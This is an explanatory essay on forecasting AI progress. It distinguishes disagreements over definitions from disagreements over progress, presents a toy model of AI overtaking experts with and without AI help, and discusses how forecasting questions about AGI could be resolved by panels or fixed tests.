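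Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, so he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about progress. He also describes AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project reserves that word for a later milestone. Comparing their views on "superintelligence in 2027" therefore requires separating the disagreement about progress from the difference in definition.

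Some disagreements fall between definition and belief. A forecaster may have a clear definition but no direct measurement of how close AI is to meeting it, and so has to choose a substitute. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons for its Automated Coder. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (AI Futures Project). He also thought that horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, going from one year to three takes

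4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 months

so this change alone would bring his date forward by about half a year. Neither the definition nor the measurements had changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later called it unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still give very different dates for HLMI if one thinks benchmarks reveal less about real ability. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

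Sarma and colleagues trace most of the real disagreement to three empirical questions: whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough for AGI or new methods are needed, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it contributes to AI research. The definition determines which of these a forecaster has to answer. For example, someone forecasting only when AI will reach a certain capability doesn't need to estimate how quickly it will spread through the economy.

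### A toy model

A simple model shows why the choice of definition matters less if AI improves quickly. All its numbers are invented. Let the distance in ability between the median professional and the best expert be 1. The AI starts level with the median professional and gains 0.5 a year, so after *t* years it has gained 0.5*t*. It passes the best unaided expert when

0.5*t* = 1

which is in year 2. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence requires a lead over the expert of twice the original distance. The AI therefore has to reach 3, and does so in year 6.

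Now suppose the expert may use AI, and that this raises her ability by a fraction *a* of whatever the AI itself has gained. Her ability after *t* years is 1 + 0.5*at*, and the AI passes her when

0.5*t* = 1 + 0.5*at*

*t* = 2 / (1 − *a*)

If *a* is 0.4, the AI passes her after 3.3 years. If *a* is 0.8, it takes 10 years. If *a* is 1, she improves as fast as the AI does and it never catches up.

In the last column of the table, the AI's pace doubles every year instead, so it gains 0.5 in the first year, 1 in the second, 2 in the third and so on.

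| What the AI has to do | Years at a steady pace | Years if the pace doubles annually |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the best unaided expert | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lead the unaided expert by twice the original distance | 6 | 2.8 |
| Pass the expert with AI help, *a* = 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Pass the expert with AI help, *a* = 0.8 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Pass the expert with AI help, *a* = 1 | Never | Never |

The choice among the first four rows moves the date by eight years if the pace is steady, but by less than two if the pace doubles annually. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development can therefore be vaguer about the definition than one who expects steady progress, unless *a* is very close to 1.

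At a steady pace, the date is also very sensitive to *a* when people get a lot of help. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.1 delays the crossing by about three months, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 delays it by ten years. A small disagreement about how much an expert gains from AI could therefore put two people's forecasts a decade apart, even if they agree on everything else. The experiments on doctors, forecasters and chess players don't give a value for *a*, which probably differs between fields.

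The model treats ability as a single number, although real systems are far ahead on some tasks and behind on others. It holds *a* constant, but in chess the benefit of having a person involved shrank as programs improved. It also leaves out cost, speed and the number of copies.

It also ignores that an expert with the same AI could tie with it by copying its answers. A value of *a* below 1 therefore makes most sense if the expert has an older system or sometimes overrules an AI answer that is better than her own.

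### Questions that somebody can settle

A forecast can only be right or wrong if somebody can eventually tell whether the event has happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, has one of the more precise wordings. It asks when machines will collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The tasks are those listed in O*NET, an American database of occupations.

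This wording fixes the comparison group, the share of tasks, and the list they come from. The year also largely settles which tools the workers have, since ChatGPT wasn't available in 2019. A forecaster who reads the question in 2035 will still know which workers it means. But the wording doesn't specify how anyone would test the machines on O*NET's thousands of tasks, or who would announce the result.

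With no judge to settle the question, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to forecast what the panel itself will later say. AGI counts as having arrived when most panellists agree it exists. This lets the institute ask about broad ideas that no single test could cover, but the answers are easy to misread. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute's report originally presented this as the probability of that scenario. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after criticism. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero, not 23%.

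A panel's verdict can also change without any change in AI. If people gradually raise their standards for AGI, a system that would have satisfied most panellists in 2026 might not satisfy most panellists in 2036.

A question with a fixed test avoids this. For example, a forecasting site could ask whether, by the end of 2032, one AI system working alone will outscore the median of 30 specialists on at least 95 of 100 office tasks. An independent body would draw the tasks at random from O*NET. The specialists could use any AI on sale on 1 January 2027. Both sides would have up to a week for each task, and graders wouldn't know whose work they were reading.

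With 30 people on each of 100 tasks, the test would take up to 3,000 person-weeks, or about 58 person-years. At $100,000 per person per year, that is roughly $6 million. A government or a large AI company could afford that, and it is far less than the $20 billion for a single problem in DeepMind's imagined contest. But the test costs less because it measures less, so an AI could pass and still be worse than the best specialists, or unable to run a laboratory for a year.

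Whoever writes a forecasting question that depends on a test has to decide what happens if nobody pays for the test by the deadline. If the question resolves to "no", forecasters have to estimate the chance that somebody will fund the test as well as the chance that AI would pass it. If the site cancels the question instead, they only have to estimate the chance that AI would pass if tested, but there may never be a result to compare with their forecast.
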